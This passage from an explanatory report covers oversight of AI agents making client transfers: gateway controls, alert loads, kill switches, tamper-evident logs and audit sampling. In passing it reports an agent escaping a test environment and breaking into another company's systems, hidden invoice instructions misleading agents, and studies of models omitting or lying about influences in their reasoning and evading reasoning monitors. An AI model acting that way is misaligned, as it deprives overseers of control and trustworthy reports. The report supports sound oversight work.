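2. The gateway looks up the client's approved list, her exposure to the bank and any room that other transfers have reserved under C3.
3. The gateway runs the controls. The transfer passes C1 to C4, but it would leave the client with less cash than she usually withdraws in a month, so the stand-in for C5 calls for a person's opinion.
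4. The gateway holds the transfer and reserves £400,000 under C3. If every control had passed, it would have released the transfer at once.
5. A reviewer receives an alert that gives the reason for the hold.
6. She reads the mandate, then approves the transfer, refuses it or contacts the client.
7. If she discovers that the agent has misread many clients' mandates, she stops it. The gateway then refuses its new proposals, and staff cancel whatever they can of the earlier ones.

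The software takes a fraction of a second, but the review may take minutes or hours, and the facts can change in that time. If the reviewer approves the transfer at 10:20 and the client's exposure to the bank has risen since 10:00, the transfer might now break C3, so the gateway has to run the controls again before it releases the money.

*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this second check into SAGE-Fin, its design for controlling agents in financial markets. Each approval is a receipt valid for one exact action and one kind of use, so a receipt for reserving room under a risk limit can't serve as permission to send an order. Without that distinction, software at the example firm might find the £400,000 reservation and treat it as permission to send an order.

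If the firm instead released the transfer at 10:00 and reviewed it afterwards, the client would wait less, but some payments can't be reversed.

### Blocks and warnings

A block stops an action even if someone confirms it, while a warning lets the action proceed once confirmed. Warnings are useful where unusual actions are often legitimate, but their effectiveness depends on how carefully whoever answers them checks the action. If an agent can answer its own warnings, they do little more than add text to the model's input.

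Citigroup's London broker had both kinds of control on 2 May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58m mistakenly created one worth $444bn. In May 2024 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, published notices describing what happened next. The broker's controls blocked $255bn of the basket. The remaining $189bn went to an algorithm that was due to sell it over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4bn of shares on European exchanges when the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later.

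The trader had seen a warning pop-up containing 711 messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading them. No block applied to the basket as a whole. The regulators also criticised the broker's real-time monitoring because staff took too long to escalate its alerts. They fined the broker £61.6m in total.

The blocks stopped more than half the basket by value and may well have prevented a much larger loss. But the part that reached the algorithm was still over 3,000 times the size of the intended sale. The example firm has a similar weakness if its agents can submit transfers in batches. A batch of 500 transfers of £900,000 totals £450m, yet each transfer satisfies C2. The firm also needs a block on the total and should not rely on a warning that people can dismiss unread.

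### Two tests of automatic checks

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested a gateway that can allow an action, deny it or send it to a person for review. If several rules apply, a denial overrides a review and a review overrides an approval, so the order of the rules makes no difference. An action that matches no rule goes to review. Some rules also require a particular type of evidence. For example, if a change to a live system needs an approved change record, ten weaker documents can't replace that record.

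The main test used 60,000 invented cases from five domains, including financial services. Each of the 30 runs generated 2,000 cases from a different random seed. Some cases contained attacks, such as forged signatures or out-of-date evidence. The gateway gave the right answer in 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action that it should have reviewed or denied. Two conventional access-control systems, which decide by a user's role or by attributes of the request, let through 71% and 86% of the attacks that they should have stopped.

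The researchers also tested the gateway with parts removed. It wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases without the evidence requirements and 8.9% without human review.

The test favoured the gateway because the researchers' own rules supplied the correct answers and treated evidence and review the same way the gateway did. The paper acknowledges this similarity as a reason for the high score. No case involved a real transfer. Even if the 60,000 cases had been a random sample of the example firm's transfers, finding no wrong approvals would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about one in 20,000, or two or three wrongly approved transfers a day.

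A smaller test better indicates how often this caution sends acceptable actions to review. Two people labelled 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law without seeing each other's answers or any system's. They agreed on every case, marking 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. The gateway again made no wrong approvals, but it sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to review. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, sent only one of the 80 to review and also made no wrong approvals. Its overall accuracy was 97.3%, against 80% for the gateway.

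Mohsenzadegan and colleagues still prefer fixed rules for the final decision, because anyone can rerun them later and get the same answer. That is a good reason for an audited firm to use them, but the extra reviews could overwhelm its staff. If the example firm's gateway also held three in eight acceptable transfers, its staff would have to review almost 19,000 a day. The real share would probably be much lower, since most transfers are more routine than cases written to test a gateway, and none of the 150 cases came from finance.

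The gateway was fast enough. It handled 40,040 requests without a failure and processed about 370 a second under the heaviest load. At that rate, it could check the example firm's 50,000 transfers in less than three minutes.

Tang and colleagues tested a prototype of SAGE-Fin on 616 cases they wrote themselves, and it gave the same yes-or-no answer as their reference version in every case. This is good evidence that the prototype follows its design, but they point out that the test doesn't measure how often the design makes safe decisions.

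One part of SAGE-Fin, which controls what an agent may tell customers, has also handled real customers' requests at an unnamed digital asset platform. This use did not test control over transfers. A team at the platform, independent of the developers, reached a strongly positive conclusion about the usefulness of this part, but the figures could not be disclosed. The paper describes three failures of the platform's previous system. In one, a customer asked how to reset an identity check and received a correct answer from the platform's procedures. When the customer asked again later in the conversation, the agent gave practically the same answer, although the repeated question needed fresh handling.

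The two papers give good reason to think that software can apply written rules quickly and consistently, but neither measured how many bad transfers a gateway would stop at a working financial firm.

### The arithmetic of alerts

To apply C5, a firm might use a monitor that flags suspicious transfers for people to review. Suppose one in 10,000 of the example firm's transfers violates a client's mandate, which makes five violations a day. The monitor catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable transfers. The expected number of alerts a day is

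(0.95 × 5) + (0.01 × 49,995) ≈ 4.75 + 500 ≈ 505.

Fewer than 1% of these alerts flag actual violations. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, which is more than five people can do in an eight-hour shift. The monitor's error rates sound low, but nearly all its alerts are false because violations are rare. For half the alerts to be correct, it would have to flag only about one in 10,500 acceptable transfers.

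At the example firm, a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Such carelessness is hard to detect because a careful reviewer would also approve about 99% of the flagged transfers. In its June 2026 consultation report, the FSB suggests investigating cases where people consistently approve what agents recommend, but this could flag careful reviewers as well as careless ones. The firm could tell them apart by planting a few invented violations among the alerts each day and counting how many each reviewer catches.

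If the monitor has a 95% chance of catching each violation and its errors are independent, it misses at least one of the day's five violations on about 23% of days (1 − 0.95⁵). Those violations go through without an alert to a reviewer, so a firm that relies on this monitor can't claim that every transfer suited the client's mandate.

Alerts also arrive unevenly. Two reviewers on duty around the clock could clear 576 alerts a day, which is enough on average. But if a sudden fall in the market sets off 200 alerts in ten minutes, the same two people would need more than eight hours to clear them. The firm would then have to either hold the flagged transfers, making clients who urgently need to sell wait, or release them before review, in which case the review is no longer in real time.

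### People and AI as monitors

The consultation report concludes that real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as firms use more agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes the FSB's advice on oversight to the limits of human review, as major banks increasingly use agents in fraud detection and payments. The FSB lists six common forms of oversight, and the table applies them to the example firm.

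| Form of oversight | At the example firm | Effect on one bad transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves every transfer | Prevents it, if the person notices the problem |
| AI in the loop | Software raises alerts and people respond | Prevents it only if the software flags it and the firm holds it |
| Human on the loop | A person steps in at intervals or when needed, such as when an agent has low confidence | Prevents it only if something prompts the person in time |
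| Human in command | Managers decide how much agents may do and set their limits | Prevents it only if it breaks one of those limits |
| Kill switch | A person halts or restricts the agents | Usually too late for this transfer, but prevents later ones |
| Contestability | A client disputes a transfer and asks the firm to put it right | Repairs some of the harm afterwards |

The example firm makes too many transfers for a person to approve each one, but it could require approval for the largest. The FSB suggests this for agents that handle customers' funds, and also suggests that two people authorise transfers above a certain value. If 200 transfers a day exceed £500,000, reviewing them would take about 17 hours, which three people could manage. Requiring approval would reduce the risk of a single large loss, but it would not have helped the retired client whose agent switched between two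 funds every day, because each transfer was only about £200,000.

According to DIGIT, the FSB's final version keeps the principle that human supervision should be proportionate to an application's risks, complexity and autonomy. This is a reasonable way to use scarce staff, but it leaves many low-value transfers without human review.

The consultation report therefore suggests that AI may have to do some of the monitoring. An AI monitor can read every transfer, including the mandate and the agent's notes, and doesn't get tired. Gemma's results on the 150 cases are mildly encouraging, but those cases did not test whether it could catch another model's mistakes.

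The main objection is that the monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of violations, regardless of their cause. With five violations a day, it would miss about one every four days. But suppose two of the five occur because the agent misreads a clause in the mandates, and the monitor misreads it in the same way. The monitor would then miss both, plus 5% of the other three, or about two violations a day.

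Mohsenzadegan and colleagues argue against letting the same model propose an action and give the final approval. Monitoring the agent with a different model should help, but two models with similar training may still share some errors. A hidden instruction in an invoice could also mislead both models if both read it. The firm can reduce the risk further by giving the monitor information the agent didn't use, such as the client's original mandate instead of the agent's summary. To find out how much the models' errors overlap, the firm should test the monitor on mistakes its own agents have made.

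The FSB says that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability", whoever does the monitoring. It also warns that human involvement does not guarantee effective oversight, because the person needs the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer who has 30 seconds for each alert and gets into trouble for delaying clients has little of all three. The manager who chose the monitor and decided how many reviewers to employ should therefore answer for the result, even if someone else approved the action.

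### Stopping agents that have gone wrong

A kill switch can shut agents down completely or restrict them in stages while people take over. The SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, a large US broker, shows how much a firm can lose if it cannot stop quickly.

In July 2012 Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one. When trading opened on 1 August, incoming orders activated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. Over about 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460m.

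Knight had no control that could block orders when the firm's total exposure became too large. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2m limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Staff monitored positions with a tool that raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

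Staff then looked for the cause while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. They would have done better to cut off the system's market access before looking for the cause.

An AI agent could do similar damage even faster. A gateway that checks 370 transfers a second could approve nearly a million in 45 minutes if each one passed the controls. The example firm's agents together normally make about 35 transfers a minute, so the gateway could automatically stop any agent that makes 100 in a minute. At the gateway's full speed, a faulty agent would reach that cap in less than a second. The cap would not catch slower mistakes, such as an agent making one unsuitable trade a day for each client.

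The switch also has to work without the agent's cooperation. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to 中财网's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026), a Chinese report on the FSB's final guidance. Shutting down the computer an agent normally runs on may not stop it once it has escaped. The firm should be able to make the gateway refuse all of an agent's proposals and, in case the gateway is faulty, have the bank reject the gateway's credentials.

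#### What a stop leaves unfinished

Suppose a manager stops all the example firm's agents at 2pm. Sixty clients have sold one fund but not yet bought its replacement, so they are holding cash that their mandates may not allow. Three clients are over C3's limit because prices have risen, and the agents can no longer sell to reduce those exposures. The bank also has instructions it hasn't yet carried out, and the firm doesn't know whether they will go through.

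Stopping everything can therefore cause breaches of its own. A more selective switch would block transfers that increase a client's exposure and let a person approve those that reduce it. This works if the gateway can still calculate exposures correctly. If the manager stopped the agents because the price data was wrong, the gateway can't reliably identify which transfers reduce exposure, so staff have to work that out themselves.

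Staff can't take over all the agents' work, since about 20,000 more transfers would normally go out before midnight. But a team of five could handle the 60 purchases and three sales in about an hour. To do that, they need a list of unfinished tasks with the purpose of each. A list of completed transfers would show that a client had sold a fund, but not that the agent was about to buy another.

Before restarting the agents, the firm should find out from the bank which instructions it carried out, and then release the reservations for those it cancelled. Otherwise, an agent might repeat a fund purchase that the bank completed just after the stop.

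## What a record can prove about a past decision

Suppose the reviewer approves the £400,000 deposit that the gateway held at 10:00, and the client complains about it six months later. An auditor must then work out what the agent did and whether the transfer met the controls. The client's balances have changed, the firm has revised its stand-in for C5, and the supplier has replaced the model. The auditor depends on what the firm kept at the time, which is why the fourth premise requires a complete, true and unaltered record.

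### What to keep for one transfer

| What the firm keeps | Entry for this transfer |
|---|---|
| Agent and model | The agent's identifier, and the model's exact version and settings |
| Instructions | The agent's standing instructions and its task, "place spare cash on deposit" |
| Data the agent saw | The client's £430,000 in cash, four banks' interest rates and a summary of her mandate |
| Proposed action | £400,000 to one of the four banks, with a unique reference |
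| Rule version | Version 31 of the gateway's rules |
| Facts the gateway used | The approved list as it stood that morning, £3.9m of exposure to the bank and £0.2m reserved for another transfer |
| Check result at 10:00 | C1 to C4 passed; held under C5 because the remaining £30,000 is less than the £45,000 she usually withdraws in a month |
| Approval | The reviewer's name, the time, what her screen showed, and her note that the client needed no more cash that month |
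| Check result at 10:20 | All passed, with exposure now at £4.1m and no other transfer pending |
| Execution | The bank's acceptance at 10:21, with its own reference |
| Ledger entry | £400,000 on the custodian's ledger, with the firm's reference |

With this record, the auditor can repeat the check for C3. At 10:00 the exposure would have been 3.9 + 0.2 + 0.4 = £4.5m. By 10:20 the other transfer had arrived, so the sum was 4.1 + 0.4, again £4.5m. If the firm had kept only the word "pass", she would have nothing to recalculate. She also needs the rule version, because the current stand-in might refuse a transfer that the old one allowed.

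The firm also needs copies of what the agent read. A link to a bank's page of interest rates is little use six months later, when the page shows different rates. The firm needs a record of what the reviewer saw on her screen too, because her approval is weaker evidence that the transfer suited the client if she saw only the agent's summary of the mandate.

In its consultation report, the FSB suggests documenting the data and tools an agent used, its reasoning at each decision point, and the outcome, including whether the agent considered its task a success. Those entries would help staff understand the agent, but the list leaves out the rule version and the figures the gateway used, which would be more useful to an auditor testing C3.

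Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, measured about 1.1 kilobytes for the compressed record of a typical agent run with eight logged events. At that size, the example firm's 50,000 transfers a day would take up 55 megabytes, or about 20 gigabytes a year. Keeping copies of the documents agents read would add to this, and for agents that read a lot, it could multiply the total by ten to a hundred. Even at the top of that range, a year's records would take up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

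### Chaining the entries together

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte fingerprints. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single digit in the record gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

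The log links its entries by including each fingerprint in the next one. If *r(i)* is the *i*th record and *H* is the hash function, then

*h(i)* = *H*(*h(i − 1)*, *r(i)*).

The software starts with an agreed value *h(0)*, combines it with the first record to get *h(1)*, combines that with the second record to get *h(2)*, and continues to *h(50,000)* at the end of the day.

Suppose record 20,000 shows a transfer of £1.2m, which breaks C2, and an employee changes the amount to £900,000. The record no longer matches its fingerprint, *h(20,000)*. If he replaces that fingerprint, the new one won't match *h(20,001)*, so he would have to replace every later fingerprint in the log too. Deleting the record also breaks the chain.

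However, an employee with full control of the log can recalculate all 30,001 fingerprints in well under a second, and the new chain will be consistent. To make such a change detectable, the firm gives the last fingerprint, *h(50,000)*, to an outsider such as its auditor at the end of each day. The employee can still rewrite the log, but its last fingerprint will no longer match the auditor's copy.

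### Proving that one record is present

Checking a single transfer in a chain requires a long proof. To connect record 20,000 to the auditor's fingerprint, the firm would have to show her the 30,000 records that follow it, or at least their fingerprints. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

With four records, the software calculates their fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then combines them in pairs to get *H(a, b)* and *H(c, d)*, and combines those two to get the top fingerprint. To prove that the third record is in the tree, the firm gives the auditor that record, along with *d* and *H(a, b)*. The auditor calculates *c* from the record, combines it with *d*, and combines the result with *H(a, b)*. If she gets the top fingerprint she already holds, the record was in the tree.

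Each level of the tree has half as many fingerprints as the one below it. Sixteen levels are enough for 2¹⁶ = 65,536 records, so the firm needs only 16 fingerprints, or 512 bytes, to prove that any one of its 50,000 records is present. It could send this proof to a client with her statement without showing her anyone else's transfers. The firm should add a random number to each record before calculating its fingerprint, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short record and test each guess against the fingerprint.

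### What a published fingerprint proves

Once an outsider holds the top fingerprint, nobody can change, remove or insert a record for that period without detection, as long as the hash function remains secure. Before the fingerprint is published, records can still be changed undetected. If the firm publishes at midnight and an agent breaks C2 at 10:00, an employee has 14 hours to rewrite the entry. Publishing every minute would cut that to a minute at most and add little data, since each fingerprint is 32 bytes.

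The firm must also give everyone the same fingerprint. A dishonest firm could keep two logs, one for its auditor and one for its clients, and each would pass its own test. Posting the fingerprints where the auditor and clients can both see them prevents this.

Publication doesn't prove that an entry was true. A false entry gets a fingerprint like any other, and the tree protects it from correction as well as tampering. Publication also doesn't prove that the log includes every action, so the firm still has to compare its log with records kept by others.

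### Synapse

The collapse of Synapse Financial Technologies, a US company that connected consumer finance apps to banks, shows how badly things can go wrong without that comparison. The banks held customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse's ledger recorded how much belonged to each customer.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May, a bank lost access to Synapse's system and froze payments, and more than 100,000 people could no longer reach their money. The court appointed as trustee Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, the US deposit insurer. In June she reported that customers were owed about $265m, while the banks held only about $180m for them.

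Nobody could easily establish where the other $85m was. Evolve, one of the banks, said most of its customers' money had moved to other banks in late 2023. It hired consultants to reconstruct the balances, but the results left many people with almost nothing. The savings app Yotta told CNBC in November 2024 that 13,725 of its customers had deposited $64.9m and been offered a total of $11.8m.

In August 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) accused Synapse of failing to keep adequate records and to make sure they matched the banks'. More than a year after the collapse, the CFPB's estimate of the shortfall still ranged from $60m to $90m. The CFPB sought a $1 penalty, which would let it compensate customers from a fund it runs for victims.

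No AI agent caused these losses, and a tamper-evident log would probably not have prevented them. The log could have shown whether anyone had altered Synapse's ledger, but an unaltered ledger can still differ from the bank's records. Reconciling the two daily would have revealed the first difference while it was presumably small and staff could still trace it. In September 2024 the FDIC proposed requiring banks to keep records of who owns the money in such pooled accounts and to reconcile them daily.

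### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang, who work at the company AlphaBitCore, combine a tamper-evident log with the gateway's decisions. Before an agent starts a task, it receives a "contract" that sets out what it may do and for how long. When the task ends, a program examines the log and issues a certificate only if the log passes a set of basic consistency checks and five further tests:

1. The gateway approved the start of the task under a contract that was in force.
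2. The gateway had allowed each action that changed something, and the action stayed within the approval.
3. No recorded change followed from a refused request.
4. The fingerprints, signatures and order of the entries are consistent.
5. The stored model version, rules and inputs match their fingerprints in the log.

The second and fourth tests matter most for the example firm because together they connect each recorded payment to a particular approval and make it hard to substitute another approval later.

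The researchers tested a prototype on one computer. They ran 10,000 attacks that bypassed the gateway and 10,000 that altered, reordered or deleted log entries. The program rejected every attack and accepted every genuine log. Rhodes and Kang point out that this confirms only that the mechanism works as designed, because each attack broke a link that the program checks. The whole process added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run, or just over two minutes a day for 50,000 transfers.

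They also prove a limit on how often an attacker could obtain a certificate for a task that broke one of the system's guarantees. If the signatures and hash function are secure, the probability is at most

a negligible amount + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + *ε*₃,

where *ε*₁ is the chance that an action is missing from the log, *ε*₂ the chance that the agent used an input it didn't declare, and *ε*₃ the chance of a clock failure. If the example firm has a 1% chance that a leaked login sends an unrecorded payment, this limit can't fall below 1%, however good the cryptography is. The firm can reduce *ε*₁ by giving one component the only credentials and making it wait for a sealed log entry before it acts.

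Because the software seals the log entry before the payment goes out, the entry can't contain the bank's response. If the bank rejects the payment, the log wrongly shows a transfer until the software adds a second entry.

The proof also depends on nobody having compromised the keys that sign the gateway's decisions and the log, but the firm would normally hold both. A dishonest firm could therefore write a false history and sign it with the real keys. The certificate protects better against a hacker or a misled agent than against the firm, so a client who distrusts the firm still needs the bank's ledger and a fingerprint that the firm published at the time.

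The certificate also can't make up for a poor rule, since each of the retired client's costly fund switches could have received a valid one.

### Evidence from hardware and mathematics

Hardware attestation can help an auditor check whether the firm actually ran the gateway code she examined. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign the program's fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor compares this fingerprint with that of the code she examined.

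Attestation takes fairly little extra computing. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of protection slowed language models' text generation by 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 processors and by less than 10% on ordinary processors. A gateway that compares numbers needs far less computing than a language model, so the slowdown would hardly matter.

But someone with physical access to the machine may be able to forge an attestation. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from recent Intel systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The example firm has physical access to any machine in its own building, so an outsider should put more trust in attestation from a machine that someone else hosts. Even sound attestation identifies only the program, and Rhodes and Kang note that a program in a protected area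 can still take actions that nobody authorised.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the firm show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. For instance, the firm could prove to a client's adviser that the client's exposure was below £5m without disclosing her holdings. The exposure would be calculated from figures whose fingerprints the firm had already published. A proof that one hidden number is below a limit takes a fraction of a second.

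Proving what a language model did takes much longer. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports needing up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At 15 minutes for each of the 50,000 transfers, the example firm would need about 520 graphics processors running around the clock. Proving has probably become faster since, but agents often use much larger models. The firm would do better to prove the gateway's checks, because the controls apply to the transfer, whichever model proposed it.

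### Signatures that have to last

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key approved a record. An auditor may need to rely on that signature years later, so it must remain hard to forge until then.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses they had separately found in some of the methods that secure internet traffic (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the methods. According to the statement, they don't immediately threaten the public or affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards institute, NIST, designed to resist quantum computers. The companies named no algorithms, so the example firm can't tell from the statement whether its signatures or hash function are affected.

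Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC's chief technology officer doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

If the firm's signature method turned out to be among those affected, both its old and new records would be less reliable. Someone who could forge a signature today could create an approval dated last March, and the firm would struggle to prove it was false. An employee could also disown a real approval by claiming it was forged. The fingerprints the firm published in March would still help if the hash function remained secure, because the forged approval wouldn't be in March's tree.

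The firm can prepare without knowing which algorithms are weak. While its old signatures are still credible, it can sign each day's top fingerprint again with a post-quantum method and have an outsider record the date. One signature covers all of that day's records, so five years of history would need about 1,826 new signatures. The firm has to do this before anyone learns to forge the old signatures, because afterwards it couldn't tell genuine ones from forged ones.

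Official advice supports moving early. NIST (2026) wants organisations to move to post-quantum methods faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems. The UK's NCSC has kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several cryptographic methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. The agency doesn't say in its guidance that anyone has broken them.

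The firm should also expect to change signature methods again. In the same week, Anthropic published separate, theoretical research and said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. NIST assessed those results and remains confident in the standards. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. If the firm stores the name of the method with each signature, it can replace one method without rebuilding the whole log.

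### Running the check again and running the model again

The auditor can repeat the gateway's check exactly if she has the proposed transfer, the facts and the correct version of the rules. C3 will give £4.5m every time she runs it. The replay must use the stored facts, because a fresh request to the bank would return today's balance.

Repeating the agent's decision is harder. A language model may give different answers to the same question even when its settings remove deliberate randomness. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked one model the same question 1,000 times with those settings and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the computer processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group slightly changes the arithmetic. After they rewrote the software to remove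 this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

The example firm could use such software if it ran the model itself. With a supplier's model, it depends on the supplier, who may have withdrawn the model by the time anybody asks about a decision. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, 16 months after releasing it, while UK investment firms have to keep their order records for five years.

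Rhodes and Kang's theorem about exact replay doesn't remove this difficulty, because it assumes that the software always responds the same way to the same inputs and that the agent declared every input. An examiner can't discover an undeclared input from the log alone.

The firm doesn't need to replay the model to show that a transfer met C1 to C4, because those controls concern the transfer and the client's accounts, not whether the agent would propose the same deposit again. Replaying the model can, however, help explain why the agent acted. If an investigator suspects that a hidden instruction in an invoice caused a payment, she can run the model many times with the instruction and many times without it. A large difference in how often the model proposes the payment would be good evidence that the instruction mattered, even though no single run reproduces the original.

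### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and logging it takes far fewer resources than running such tests. The FSB suggests that this reasoning can help people understand how an agent reached its goal, though it calls this "short of full explainability". The log's value depends on whether the reasoning includes what actually influenced the model.

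In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that appeared to give away the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it didn't mention the hint, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more honest.

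Asking the model directly may not help. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden extended the experiment and found that models denied relying on hints that had changed their answers, even when the instructions allowed them to use the hints.

Other experiments are more encouraging. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but a harder task may force it to write out its steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models could hide their intentions in such tasks only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that a monitor that read models' reasoning generally detected misbehaviour better than one that saw only their actions and answers.

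The FSB is therefore right that firms should log the reasoning, but an auditor should give more weight to what it contains than to what it leaves out. For example, suppose agents must not use one client's orders when they trade for another. If an agent writes "client 88 is about to buy, so buy first", the firm has a strong reason to investigate. If the reasoning never mentions client 88, that is weak evidence that the agent followed the rule. An agent that mentioned other clients' orders as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used would do so in only about 25 of every 100 trades that those orders influenced. Newer models may mention such influences more or less often, and trading is quite different from a quiz.

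The firm may not even have the agent's original reasoning, because some AI companies give customers only a summary. For this rule, the log of what the agent read is better evidence. If that log is complete and client 88's orders never reached the agent, directly or through another agent, they can't have influenced the trade, whatever the agent wrote about its reasons.

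## Testing past decisions

Suppose the example firm has a complete and true record of a year's transfers, about 18 million. The claim's fifth premise is that an independent person can use this record to confirm that every transfer stayed within the controls. How much an auditor can confirm depends on how many transfers she tests and whether her test gives the right answer for each one.

### How an auditor tests a control

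An auditor testing C1, which allows transfers only to destinations on the client's approved list, starts with the control's design. She works out what could go wrong, such as an agent paying a fraudster, and whether C1 would prevent it if it worked as described. A gateway that used a week-old copy of the list would fail at this stage, because the client might have removed an account since then.

Next, she selects past transfers and applies the rule to each again, using the approved list as it stood at the time. Under ISAE 3402, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) reprints, she can't rely on what staff tell her. She also has to find out how the firm applied the control, how consistently, and who or what applied it. If the record of a selected transfer is missing and she can't test it another way, she counts the transfer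 as a failure. Even if last year's result was good, she can't test less this year.

She then investigates the failures. Suppose one of 300 selected transfers went to an unapproved account because the gateway had stopped working for ten minutes. About 350 transfers went out unchecked in that time, so she should test them all. Under the standard, she can treat a failure as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances, after extra work to establish that the failure doesn't affect the rest of the transfers.

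The standard allows lighter testing of automated controls because software normally applies a rule the same way every time. If the auditor confirms that the gateway's rule is correct and that nobody can change it without approval, she may have good evidence that it worked all year. This is reasonable for C1 and C2, but much less convincing when a language model judges C5, since the model may give different answers to the same question.

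### A report covering a period

The auditor could present her results in a Type 2 report, which includes her opinion, the firm's description of its system, and the firm's statement that the controls worked. She has to list her tests and every failure she found, with the sample size, even when her opinion is clean. A client who wants to know about individual transfers should therefore read the list of tests as well as the opinion.

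The firm usually chooses the objectives that the report covers, and the auditor checks that they are reasonable. ISAE 3402 concerns controls relevant to clients' financial reporting, so the firm would probably need a separate report for C5. An ISAE 3402 report can exclude suppliers' controls if it discloses the exclusion. If a supplier runs the gateway's computers, a clean opinion may therefore not cover the people who can switch the gateway off.

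In the standard's model report, the auditor warns that controls "may not prevent or detect all errors or omissions" and may stop working after the period ends. If the firm replaces its agents' model on 2 January, a report for the year to 31 December contains no tests of the new model.

### How much a clean sample can show

*AS 2315*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives an example in which an auditor who finds no failures among 60 items may conclude that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed 5%. At the example firm, 5% would be 2,500 transfers a day. That tolerance can make sense in an audit of a company's accounts, because a payment without a recorded approval may still be genuine and correctly recorded, but it is far too loose for a claim about every decision.

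If a proportion *p* of all transfers break a control, the chance that a random sample of *n* transfers contains none of them is about

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a clean sample would be unlikely if 1% or more of transfers broke a control. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. But 1% of a day's transfers is 500, so the auditor can't rule out slightly fewer than 500 violations, though the sample isn't evidence that there were that many.

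For larger samples, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. The table assumes that the auditor draws her sample from the whole year.

| Transfers tested, all clean | Upper limit on the violation rate | Average violations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% | about 2,500 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 50 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 5 |

The limit hardly depends on how many transfers the firm makes. If its agents made twice as many, a clean sample of 300 would still support a violation rate below 1% and the auditor's report would look the same, but that rate could now mean 1,000 violations a day.

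To support a claim about every decision, a test must be able to detect a single violation. If one of a day's 50,000 transfers broke a control, a random sample of *n* transfers would include it with probability *n* ÷ 50,000. A 95% chance of finding it would require testing 47,500 transfers, and testing the other 2,500 would add little work.

#### What the arithmetic assumes

These figures assume that the auditor selects at random from a complete list and judges every selected transfer correctly. If she selects from the gateway's log, she can't find the payment that the departed analyst's agent sent around the gateway. The PCAOB similarly warns that a sample of recorded items can't reveal items left out of the accounts. She should select transfers from the custodian's ledger and then look for each one in the log.

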